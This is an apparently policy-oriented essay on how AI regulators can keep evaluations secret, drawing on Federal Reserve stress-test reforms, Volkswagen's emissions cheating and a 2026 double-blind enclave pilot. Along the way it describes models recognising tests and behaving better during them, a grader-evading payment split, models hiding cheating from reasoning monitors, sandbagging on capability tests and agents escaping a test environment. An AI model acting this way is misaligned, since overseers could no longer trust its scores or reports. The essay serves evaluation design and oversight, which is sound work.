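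The House Financial Services Committee, which supports disclosure, also answers the worry about gaming. It argues in a statement that if banks get better results after disclosure without becoming less risky, the fault lies in the models. That is true, but any usable model has weaknesses, and disclosure makes them easier to repair as well as to exploit. Much therefore depends on whether the Fed can revise its models faster than banks can adapt to them.

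Michael Barr, the Fed governor who most consistently opposed reforms to make stress tests more transparent, warned of gaming and of an "ossified exercise" that would give false comfort in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He had earlier compared full transparency to handing out the test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*.

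The Fed committed to the reforms in December 2024 and formally proposed them in April and October 2025. In February 2026 it decided to leave the banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because the requirements would no longer reflect the banks' most recent risks. He saw the delay as evidence that public comment makes the test stagnate.

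The Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will seek public comment each year on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. From 2028, it will average each bank's last two results. The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr voted against the rules and said they would significantly weaken the test.

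The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). They said the Fed now discloses the models' equations, variables and coefficients before the test, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, 2026). All 32 banks passed in 2026, but the Fed had already decided that the results would not change their requirements that year. The passes are therefore little evidence about gaming, and evidence on whether Barr was right will come only from later tests.

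Two details of the reforms could be useful for AI. The first is the date of the accounts on which banks are tested, which the October 2025 proposal would move from the end of December to the end of September. The Fed published its draft scenarios for 2026 on 24 October, and if it keeps to that timetable, banks will see each scenario only after the date of the accounts it applies to. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to hand over a fixed copy of a model before seeing the test.

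The other is a change for banks with large trading businesses. The Fed will test them against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss, so a bank gains little by preparing for only one. A regulator could likewise give a model two different tests of the same behaviour and count the worse score.

The fairness objection also applies to AI. A developer that cannot sell its model because of a secret test has a reasonable claim to know what standard it failed and to contest the result. The regulator can explain the standard and have independent experts check the test without publishing the questions.

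But gaming a test is easier for an AI developer than for a bank. A bank has to buy and sell real assets, which takes time and may lose money, whereas a developer can fine-tune a copy of its model and try again, sometimes within hours. The Fed also runs the bank's stress test itself, using data the bank reports. The bank can misreport its data or change its investments, but its loans don't become safer just while they are being tested. An AI model might detect a test and behave more safely until it ends, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

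### Volkswagen's cars and on-road tests

Regulators traditionally tested a new car's exhaust in a laboratory. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Every manufacturer faced the same conditions, which made the test fair and repeatable, but also easy to recognise.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that could detect an emissions test. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the test the car runs on rollers, so the wheels turn but the driver hardly steers. When these signals matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road the controls were less effective, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

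Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference without knowing about the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned them to measure the emissions of three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The Volkswagens met the limit in the laboratory but emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagen results.

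The engineers published their findings in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the cars again and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models until it explained the high emissions. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

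Before the scandal, the European Union was already developing an on-road test to supplement the laboratory test. It made the on-road test compulsory for new types of car in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Testers drive a car fitted with portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic, weather and driving style vary, so software cannot recognise the test simply by looking for a fixed pattern of speeds.

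This realism makes the results less exact, so regulators at first let diesel cars emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. They have since tightened this allowance. The rules also set ranges for temperature and altitude, and a manufacturer could still design a car that is clean only within them. Since 2020, EU law has therefore also required national authorities to test cars already on the market.

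An AI regulator can copy the basic method by measuring the same behaviour in tests and in real use, then investigating any large difference. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance how the model distinguishes tests from real use. But a car emits exhaust whenever its engine runs, so one two-hour drive can reveal a problem, whereas a model's worst behaviour might occur in only 1 of every 100,000 conversations. Reviewers also cannot identify that behaviour as reliably as an instrument measures a gas.

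The two cases also differ in intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so investigators could look for the program and for the people who ordered it. A model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, as o3 did. A law that punishes only deliberate cheating would not cover this case.

On the other hand, testers can experiment on an AI model more easily than on a car. They can give thousands of copies the same task and change one clue at a time, such as an obviously invented company name. If the model behaves worse when the name looks real, the testers have probably found one of the clues it uses to recognize a test.

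An AI model that recognises tests also weakens the developer's incentive to fix faults in Lazear's model. When a fix costs 1 and the regulator secretly tests 20 of 100 behaviours, the developer expects to lose 2 for each fault it leaves in place. If the AI recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the expected loss falls to 0.4, which is less than the cost of a fix, so the developer has no financial reason to fix anything. Unless the regulator makes its tests harder to recognise or raises the penalty, it would have to test more than 50 behaviours to restore that reason.

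## Choosing which evaluations developers may train against

A regulator can publish some parts of a test and withhold others, as the Federal Reserve does with its stress tests. It can also decide separately what the public may see, what the developer may see and what the developer may use in training.

### What a regulator can disclose

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether AI agents that buy supplies for companies stay within their spending limits. Its test has eight parts, which the regulator could disclose separately.

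| Part | In the example | What a developer could do with it | Proposed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The agent must not exceed its limit without approval | Train the model to follow the rule in general | Publish |
| Threat | Agents that run up debts or pay fraudsters | Look for related faults outside the test | Publish, except details that help attackers |
| Method | Simulated jobs that the agent can finish only by overspending | Build similar jobs, which may teach the model to recognise the test | Publish in outline |
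| Sample items | An order of chairs for €520, with a limit of €500 | Train on them and on close copies | Publish a few and never score them |
| All items | 400 jobs | Train on the whole test | Withhold until the test retires |
| Grader | A program that looks for payments above €500 | Find out what the program overlooks | Show to independent experts |
| Score | 97% | Keep whichever version scores best | Publish |
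| Individual failures | Records of the 12 jobs in which the agent overspent | Repair the fault, or train on those 12 jobs | Depends on the type of test |

The last column is a proposal. No regulator is known to have adopted a scheme like this.

The grader needs as much protection as the questions. In the example, an agent that splits the €520 order into two payments of €260 would pass. A model trained against the grader might find this trick through reward hacking, which NIST warns about, even if the developer did not intend it. Outside experts should check the grader, because hiding it from everyone would leave the gap in place.

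People disagree most about how much to tell developers about individual failures. *Closed-Source Evaluations* (Jono, 2024) proposes telling them only that a model failed, not what it did wrong.

Current US practice is secretive even about the first row of the table. The June order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) directs agencies to share their classified assessments of models' hacking ability with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not specify whether to share a verdict, a score or the test items. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one are also secret. The government's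 testing centre has been more open in other work. When it compared China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, it used nine public benchmarks and one internal test.

The EU has more detailed rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access to a model, which helps keep the questions secret. If the Commission later moves towards a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and can ask for the documents they mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full versions but may not pass them on to the developer. The Commission's internal documents are exempt from disclosure, and this exemption might cover a test that its own staff wrote.

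The regulation also allows a developer to use documents from the file only for that case and related proceedings. It does not mention training, but this limit seems to rule out training a model on test items from the file. If so, the limit is the closest thing in EU law to a ban on training against a regulator's test, although it applies only after the Commission has sent preliminary findings.

### Five deciding questions

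Five questions can help a regulator decide how much of a test to disclose. They follow from the experiments and cases described so far, but no regulator has endorsed them.

The most important consideration is whether training on a test produces the quality being tested or only a passing result. This depends largely on what the grader observes. If the grader checks whether money left an account, a model that always passes has at least avoided that harm in the tested situations. If it checks whether the model's reasoning sounds honest, the model can learn to write honest-sounding reasoning without changing its behavior.

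A regulator should also ask whether it has a second test that is independent of the first. The earlier calculation with 1,000 candidate models showed that a similar test does less to restore confidence. A regulator with only one good test of deception should therefore keep it secret. If it has three that work in different ways, it can release one.

Some tests would spread dangerous knowledge. A set of difficult questions about nerve agents, with correct answers, partly serves as instructions. A list of prompts that get past a filter helps attackers until the developer fixes the filter. But a criminal would learn very little from the 400 purchasing jobs.

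Each disclosure uses up test items, so it matters how fast testers can replace them. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 scenarios, uses 200 to test each new version of a model, and tests five versions a year. If it gives the developer all 200 each time, it runs out within a year. If it gives the developer only the scenarios the model fails, and the model fails 5%, it loses 10 per version, or 50 a year. Its staff could probably write 50 new purchasing tasks in a few weeks, but replacing 50 laboratory tasks would take longer if each one required a trial with human volunteers.

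Finally, the regulator should ask whether the developer has to see a failure to repair it, because a description is often enough. If the regulator reports that the agent overspends when a supplier sets a deadline, the developer can write its own exercises about deadlines without seeing the 12 failed jobs. Some safety researchers would go further and have an AI reviewer turn each failure into a general principle, then train the model on the principle instead of penalising the particular answer. They expect this to leave fewer hidden faults, but nobody has shown that it does. Even a description reveals part of the test, so the regulator needs some withheld jobs in which the pressure comes from something other than a deadline.

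A prompt that defeats a filter is dangerous to publish, but the developer needs it to repair the filter. The regulator can instead send the prompt to the developer privately.

### Five families of tests

The table applies these questions to five families of tests. The two middle columns are again a proposal.

| Family | What developers may train on | What to withhold | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
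| Misuse safeguards | Known attacks, including every bypass that testers find | New kinds of attack, and new harmless requests | Whether to publish bypasses after the repair |
| Dangerous capabilities | A separate practice set, and only on copies that nobody will release | All scored items and answers | The US government keeps even its criteria secret; the Cato Institute wants them public |
| Behaviour, such as deception or exceeding authority | Principles, published scenarios and the developer's own exercises | Scenarios with other settings and pressures, long audits and at least one probe | Jono would disclose no failures; other researchers would train on the best tests available |
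| Evaluation awareness and honest visible reasoning | Nothing by default; research copies are an exception | Probes, monitors and the items used to measure awareness | Santos-Grueiro trains against awareness; Nanda defends research on training with internals |
| Past incidents | The incident itself and exercises based on it | Variants with the same cause in a different setting | How soon to publish technical details |

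Blocking a known attack on a model's misuse safeguards is useful even if it does nothing against other attacks, so developers should train on every bypass they learn about. But success against known attacks is weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. Suppose a model blocks 99% of the attacks it trained on and 60% of attacks of a new kind. Someone who tries five new attacks, each with an independent 40% chance of working, has a 92% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.6⁵). The regulator needs the block rate for new attacks, along with results from a test on unfamiliar harmless requests.

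Publishing a bypass after the repair would help other developers whose models have the same weakness. However, nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so publication would give attackers a method that keeps working on those copies. The regulator could warn other developers privately first.

The case for allowing some training is strongest for behaviour tests, because the gains carried over to withheld tests in both OpenAI and Apollo's experiment and Anthropic's automated one. Withheld tests should differ from the disclosed ones in more than their wording. For example, an agent trained on purchasing jobs could be tested with a limit on how many customers it may email or which files it may open. If it has learned to respect limits in general, it should do better on these tests too.

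Some researchers who favour this kind of training make an exception for scheming. They would train a model not to cheat on programming tasks or do careless work, but if they found clear evidence that it was secretly working against its developer, they would usually not release it. Training until the evidence disappeared could produce a model that hides its plans better.

Honest visible reasoning deserves more protection because developers use it to detect many other faults. In one OpenAI experiment, a monitor read a model's reasoning while the model trained on programming tasks, and penalised signs of cheating. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Developers can also cause this damage unintentionally, and safety researchers point out that Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' reasoning more than once. A mandate should therefore require developers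 to promise to avoid this mistake and to check their training systems for it.

A complete ban would cover some ordinary training methods. For example, OpenAI and Apollo fine-tuned their models on examples that included the reasoning, which is different from penalising suspicious thoughts. Some researchers consider such fine-tuning fairly safe. But another researcher, who has seen versions of o3 from before its safety training, reports that their reasoning lacked the worst of the odd, repetitive phrases found in the released model, though this doesn't prove that safety training caused the change. A regulator could allow such fine-tuning if the developer measures how readable and informative the reasoning is before and after.

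Training against evaluation awareness could also hide it without removing it. Santos-Grueiro's method may be worth trying on research copies, but a developer that used it on a released model would need something other than the probe to check whether the model could still tell tests from real use.

Tests built from past incidents don't stay secret for long. News reports and technical analyses of the Hugging Face breach will enter the training data of later models, and developers should train against that kind of breach anyway. A model's good behavior in a reconstruction of the incident is therefore weak evidence that it would behave well elsewhere. The regulator can write tests that keep the cause of an incident but change the setting. Instead of impossible hacking tasks and a shared server, agents might get accounts that cannot be balanced and a shared folder that belongs to another department.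 For the Medicare breach, testers could leave a weakness in a private land register and ask an agent to research house prices.

Publishing the full technical report on an incident immediately can help other companies learn from it sooner, but it may also expose the victim to further attacks and reveal material meant for withheld tests. A reasonable compromise is to publish the cause quickly, and the detailed logs only after the victim has repaired its systems and the regulator has written variants of the incident for those tests.

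### How capability scores can mislead in both directions

Training on a test for dangerous capabilities can make its score too high or too low. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about release, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds informed by evaluations, so either error can lead to the wrong precautions.

Suppose any model that scores 60% or more on a multiple-choice test about chemical weapons needs extra security. One model can answer only 45% of such questions, but it scores 85% because its training data included copies of the test. Its developer then pays for precautions that the model may not need. The regulator also can't tell when a later model acquires the real ability if every model trained on the questions scores 85%. New questions of the same difficulty would expose the problem.

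A second model can answer 70% of the questions, but further training has taught it to refuse them or give wrong answers. If it scores 25%, it looks no better than guessing. The developer may not have intended to deceive anyone, because ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse such questions, and a careless tester may count refusals as wrong answers.

A score far below chance can show that a model is deliberately answering incorrectly. Guessing on 200 four-option questions yields about 50 correct answers, so a model that answers every question and gets only 20 right almost certainly knows many of the correct answers and is avoiding them. A score of exactly 25% provides no such evidence, because guessing would produce about the same result.

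Training a model on a test for dangerous capabilities may also teach it those capabilities. A model that practises on 1,000 realistic hacking exercises may become better at hacking, in which case its higher score is accurate. Testers sometimes have to fine-tune a model to find its limits, but they should use separate practice questions and keep the resulting copy in secure storage. Otherwise, developers could release a model that testing has made more dangerous.

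### Suppressed and removed knowledge

A model has suppressed knowledge if the knowledge is still in its weights but it doesn't normally use it. A model whose developer has removed the knowledge would have to learn it again. Both models may get the same score on an ordinary test.

To check whether a low-scoring model lacks knowledge or just isn't showing it, testers can try fine-tuning a copy on a small practice set and then asking it different questions. In an invented example, a model scores 25% at first and 68% after training on 100 practice questions. A hundred questions are too few to teach a whole branch of chemistry, so the model probably had most of the knowledge already. Testers could give the same practice to a similar model that was never trained on the chemistry material. If its score rises only from 25% to 28%, the practice taught very little. This comparison would work with any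 real test for which a suitable second model exists.

A failed attempt to recover the knowledge is weaker evidence, because a better method might have succeeded. Testers should report which methods they tried and how much training they used, and should not claim that the knowledge is gone.

The difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters most when other people can change the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it to recover suppressed knowledge, and so can a thief who steals a closed one. If the weights stay on the developer's computers and customers cannot fine-tune them, suppression and good filters may be enough. A regulator should therefore demand stronger evidence that the knowledge has been removed before a developer publishes a model's weights.

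Developers can try to remove knowledge from a model by further training, or keep the relevant texts out of its pretraining data. In both cases the regulator should withhold from developers the questions it uses to check the result. If a developer removes knowledge by training on the test questions, the model may lose those answers but retain the rest of the related knowledge.

### Results before and after safeguards

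A single figure cannot show both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The following example compares two invented models. For simplicity, each model's safeguards let through easy and hard questions equally often.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous questions it can answer correctly without safeguards | 80% | 5% |
| Dangerous questions its safeguards let through | 5% | 80% |
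| Dangerous questions that get a correct answer in the product | 4% | 4% |
| Correct answers if an attacker gets around the safeguards | 80% | 5% |

If a regulator tests only the finished products, Model A and Model B look equally safe. But Model A would become far more dangerous if someone bypassed its filters. Model B's safeguards are poor, which does little harm now but would matter a great deal if the developer reused them on a more capable successor. Testing only without safeguards would be no better, because a capable model would get the same result whether it had excellent filters or none.

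Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) show the same problem with four real models from 2024 in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the models' refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but answered only 55% and 45% of the knowledge questions correctly.

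Bowen and colleagues did not have access to versions without safeguards, so the mild questions were only a substitute. They describe the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. Still, a regulator who looked only at knowledge would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, and one who looked only at compliance would have grouped it with the two less knowledgeable models.

They recommend that companies report both kinds of result and how well the safeguards resist deliberate attack. At a minimum, a company should disclose whether the model without safeguards crosses a danger threshold set in advance. They also want government institutes to be able to test that version themselves. This has begun in the United States, where Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the federal testing centre models with few or no safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted similar terms in 2024.

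Publishing these results need not reveal the questions. Nobody can learn how to make a weapon from a score of 80% on a secret chemistry test, though a thief might use the score to decide which model to steal. For the most dangerous subjects, a regulator could publish only whether the model crossed the threshold.

### The case for publishing everything

Supporters of full publication argue that it is only fair for developers to know what standard they have to meet, and for a small company to be able to prepare as well as one whose staff have friends in the testing agency. Other scientists also need the questions and the grader to repeat the test and find its mistakes.

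The Cato Institute adds that secret testing gives the public no reason to trust the result. If a model passes, people may suspect political favouritism, and if it fails, its developer may suspect the same. Outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluators are competent. A Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, similarly observes that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests to assess car safety.

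The comparison with medicines is limited because a model trained on a published test may, in effect, learn the questions and change its behavior to match, which a drug in a clinical trial can't do. But most of the Cato Institute's complaints are about hidden definitions and criteria, and it accepts that agencies should withhold details that would help attackers. A regulator could meet most of these complaints by publishing the first three parts of the test in the table above, without releasing the scored items.

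This does not solve the problem of repeating the test. One answer is to let independent experts examine it in private. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified American standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. The extra step would take time and money, but these centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. They depend on the government for funding rather than on AI developers, so they would find it easier to resist pressure from a company than from the agencies that sponsor them.

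Regulators can also publish all of a test's items once it is retired, which lets outsiders find its mistakes, though too late to correct the original decisions. Until then, reports could state what is missing and whether this affects the conclusions, as the European Commission's AI Office suggests in its *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027. The AI Office also asks on what grounds a developer may redact the findings of evaluators who work inside the company, and for how long it may delay them.

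### The case for keeping tests closed

Jono argues for secrecy because developers learn too much from failed tests. If evaluators explain each failure, a developer can adjust the model until it passes, whether or not the problem is gone. If they report only that the model failed, the developer has to predict and prevent faults itself. Jono had in mind tools for inspecting a model's internals, which tend to stop working when developers train against them. Keeping the tools secret would also give evaluators better evidence of how well they predict a model's behaviour.

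One objection is that the developer may be unable to repair a fault it cannot see. Jono might reply that a company unable to find a serious fault with its own tests does not understand its model well enough to release it. That is reasonable for deception in an unreleased model, but much less so for a broken filter in a product that millions of people are using, because attackers can exploit the fault while the developer searches for it.

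In 2024, a commenter on Jono's post doubted that evaluators had enough power over the leading developers to simply announce that a model had failed, and thought they would need strict regulation to back them. The EU has since gained the power to restrict or withdraw models, but American evaluators still work mostly under voluntary agreements and may have to offer developers useful feedback in return for access.

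Secrecy can also discourage expensive repairs, as in Lazear's model, unless the regulator tests often or imposes high penalties.

Governments also want secrecy because they know about threats they can't discuss in public. In IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, Chris Lehane of OpenAI welcomes the American order partly because the government can see security threats and use classified systems that companies cannot. The Semafor columnist adds that knowledge of models' offensive hacking abilities could be strategically valuable. These are good reasons to classify test items built on real weaknesses in defence systems, but weak reasons to hide the definition of a covered model.

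All of this assumes that a regulator can keep its questions secret while it runs them on a developer's model. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), current methods do this poorly. The next section covers possible remedies.

### The case for training on the best tests

Some safety researchers think developers worry too much about keeping their tests out of training. They argue that training on a test may correct a fault that testing alone would only reveal, so developers should train on their most accurate tests and accept weaker ones for the final check. If the training tests are accurate and varied enough, the model may find it easier to learn good behaviour than a way to fool all of them. One researcher draws a comparison with parents, who rarely avoid teaching a child good manners in some situations just to see whether their other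 lessons have worked.

Critics reply that the developer would then have no reliable way to tell good behaviour from hidden misconduct. They regard withholding a test from training as a basic requirement of machine learning, and would give it up only in an emergency. Defenders of training answer that researchers can also judge a training method by thinking through what it rewards, and that a weaker withheld test still provides some evidence.

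An invented example shows when the exchange would be worthwhile. A strong test passes 95% of sound models and 5% of unsound ones, while a weak test passes 80% of sound models and 40% of unsound ones. The example assumes that the two tests are independent, that 80% of models are sound at the start, and that a test provides no evidence once the developer has trained on it.

| | Trains on the weak test, withholds the strong one | Trains on the strong test, withholds the weak one |
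|---|---|---|
| Sound models after training | 85% | 95% |
| Confidence after a pass on the withheld test | 99.1% | 97.4% |

Withholding the strong test gives more confidence in the models that pass, even though fewer models are sound. Training on it would give as much confidence only if it made about 98% of models sound. But if the developer will release the model whatever the withheld test shows, training on the strong test is clearly better, because it makes 95% of models sound instead of 85%. A regulator that allows developers to train on their best tests should therefore be sure that it wouldn't block a model on the remaining evidence.

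Developers also need to consider which tests they can replace. They can write new behaviour scenarios every month, but if a model stops revealing its plans in its reasoning, they may not be able to make it start again. Several researchers would therefore make visible reasoning the first thing to keep out of training.

### Training several versions and comparing them

The disagreement is partly about facts that experiments could settle. One safety researcher has proposed that AI companies train several versions of a model under different rules, study them and release none of them. The versions would include:

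- one with the company's normal training, except that nothing rewards or penalises the visible reasoning;
- one trained on every available signal, including safety tests, monitors and the model's internals;
- one with only the simplest form of alignment training, and with all text about recent AI models filtered out of its data;
- one for which the company makes every plausible choice that might encourage misconduct, without directly training the model to misbehave.

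If the version trained on every signal did no better than the normal one on a new test, the extra training would have achieved little. Nobody knows how often unsound models pass a real test, which is a problem for the earlier calculations. The last version could help, because testing a model that its developers have good reason to think unsound would give them a rough estimate for at least one kind of unsound model.

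Critics object that training on every signal makes the tests useless. The proposal's author replies that this matters only if the company then relies on the model, and that these versions are for research. Cost is a more serious problem. The experiments would be most informative with models close to the size of the company's best, and nobody in the discussion estimated the price. Smaller models would be cheaper, but their results might not carry over. The last version could also be dangerous to keep. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be secure, so a regulator should insist on strict isolation before any company creates a model that is more likely to misbehave.

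A regulator could ask for a less demanding comparison. The developer takes two copies of a model that has nearly finished training, trains one on the disclosed tests and leaves the other unchanged, then gives both the same withheld test. If the unchanged copy misbehaves in 25 of 500 runs and the trained copy in 5, the training has taught the model something beyond the disclosed questions. If both misbehave in about 25, the training has probably improved only the score on the disclosed tests. The regulator would still have to check that the trained copy had not simply become better at recognising when it was being tested.

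## Running withheld tests without revealing them

If a regulator runs a secret test by sending the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. If the regulator instead asks for the model's weights and runs the test itself, the developer has to hand over its most valuable property and trust the regulator to keep it secure.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* defines this conflict as a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep to itself. Evaluators want to know exactly which version they are testing, and they often need a copy without safeguards. Developers don't really need to read the questions, but they want assurance that evaluators are staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluators work, which exposes the test.

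Evaluators mostly access a model through its developer's interface. Some developers promise certain customers not to keep records of their queries, but outsiders have no good way to verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from giving evaluators a different model from the one customers get. Volkswagen's cars had to detect an emissions test by themselves, but an AI developer usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. The position paper suggests giving each version an arbitrary identification code so evaluators can check that customers get the version they tested.

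A neutral intermediary could hold both the test and the model, but both sides would have to trust it, and developers would have to give up some control. The paper's other suggestions are cryptography and special hardware. Google DeepMind and its partners tried the hardware approach in 2026.

### The August 2026 pilot

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with confidential questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the two sides.

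OpenMined had rehearsed the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, as described in its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, an open model, in place of Anthropic's own, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing a real secret.

The method depends on a secure enclave, a sealed environment inside a computer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the enclave protects both sides. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown, so the company that owns the computer cannot read the contents. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software inside, which changes if anyone alters the software before it loads.

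Encryption alone would not keep the questions secret, because the enclave might be running a program that copies them to the developer. Each side therefore has to know what the other's program does, even though both programs may contain trade secrets. PySyft lets each side hide parts of its code. A separate tool then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding numbers, and none that can send data out.

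The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special power.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compares it with the one it expects.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions to practise with.
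5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves or rejects it.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

AVERI's questions came from an AILuminate reserve that no model had ever processed. AILuminate is a benchmark of requests for harmful help with subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's institute then used its own questions to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

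Trask and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot provides no public evidence on how safe the model is. They put the extra computing at less than 5%, but they took that figure from an earlier Nvidia publication rather than measuring it in the pilot. They give no total cost. They say the main obstacle was the human work of legal agreements and code review.

### How blind was it?

In the pilot, "double-blind" means that Gemini's weights stay hidden from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions stay hidden from Google, according to Isaac and colleagues. In medicine, the term means that neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the real drug, but both evaluators in the pilot knew which model they were testing.

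The technical report gives several reasons to qualify the second half of that claim. Some of the code that ran Gemini was Google's own, and the project could not open all of it to inspection or restrict it to the approved list. That code ran inside the enclave, where the questions have to be readable. Google's services also signed and verified the statement of what software the enclave was running. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.

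An enclave is meant to be secure unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together to break it. The cloud company normally has little interest in a test's outcome, but here it was Google, which was also the developer that the test had to be hidden from.

None of this suggests that Google read the questions. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. Its protection was much better than a promise to keep no records, but it still had to trust Google in ways that "double-blind" does not suggest. A regulator that copies the method should run the enclave on another company's cloud, have an independent party verify the fingerprint, and insist on code that the evaluator can check.

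An outside review of the pilot would also help, since the participants wrote the technical report. The report's lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the software's early funders.

### What the pilot leaves open

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that ran on a single processor and was no longer new. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, thirteen months before the announcement. The largest models need many processors, and every connection between them would have to be encrypted, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

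A sealed test can also be a bad test. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate doesn't mean a model is safe. It also notes that experts invented the prompts and that results vary considerably. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any evaluation measured and what claims that supports. The pilot showed that two organisations could bring a real model and a real secret test together under these conditions, but not that the test predicts anything about Gemini's behaviour.

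Agents are harder to test this way, because the enclave keeps the questions secret by blocking contact with the outside. Suppose an agent has to investigate a fictional company that has hidden a chemical leak. If it searches the live internet for the company's name, anyone who can read the search engine's logs can see part of the test. The evaluator can put imitation websites inside the enclave, but these may make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested.

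Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models for hacking, because a model that tampered with its surroundings would change the fingerprint and the system would halt. That may be optimistic, since the measurements they describe are made as each layer of software loads and might not show a change that a model makes later.

The pilot also returned only the model's answers. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because of evaluation awareness. An enclave could in principle also run an evaluator's probe, but the developer would have to approve code that reads its model's internals, and the output might reveal some of the secrets the enclave is meant to protect.

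### How results give a test away

Whenever a tester reports a result, it reveals something about the test, even if every item stays secret. One bit of information is enough to answer one yes-or-no question, so a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit. An exact score on a 200-item test has 201 possible values, from 0 to 200, so it carries at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. A report that marks each item as passed or failed carries up to 200 bits.

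| What the tester reports | Most it can reveal in one report | Most it can reveal in three reports |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail verdict | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| A verdict on each of eight kinds of misconduct | 8 bits | 24 bits |
| An exact score out of 200 | 7.7 bits | 23 bits |
| The result on each of 200 yes-or-no items | 200 bits | 600 bits |

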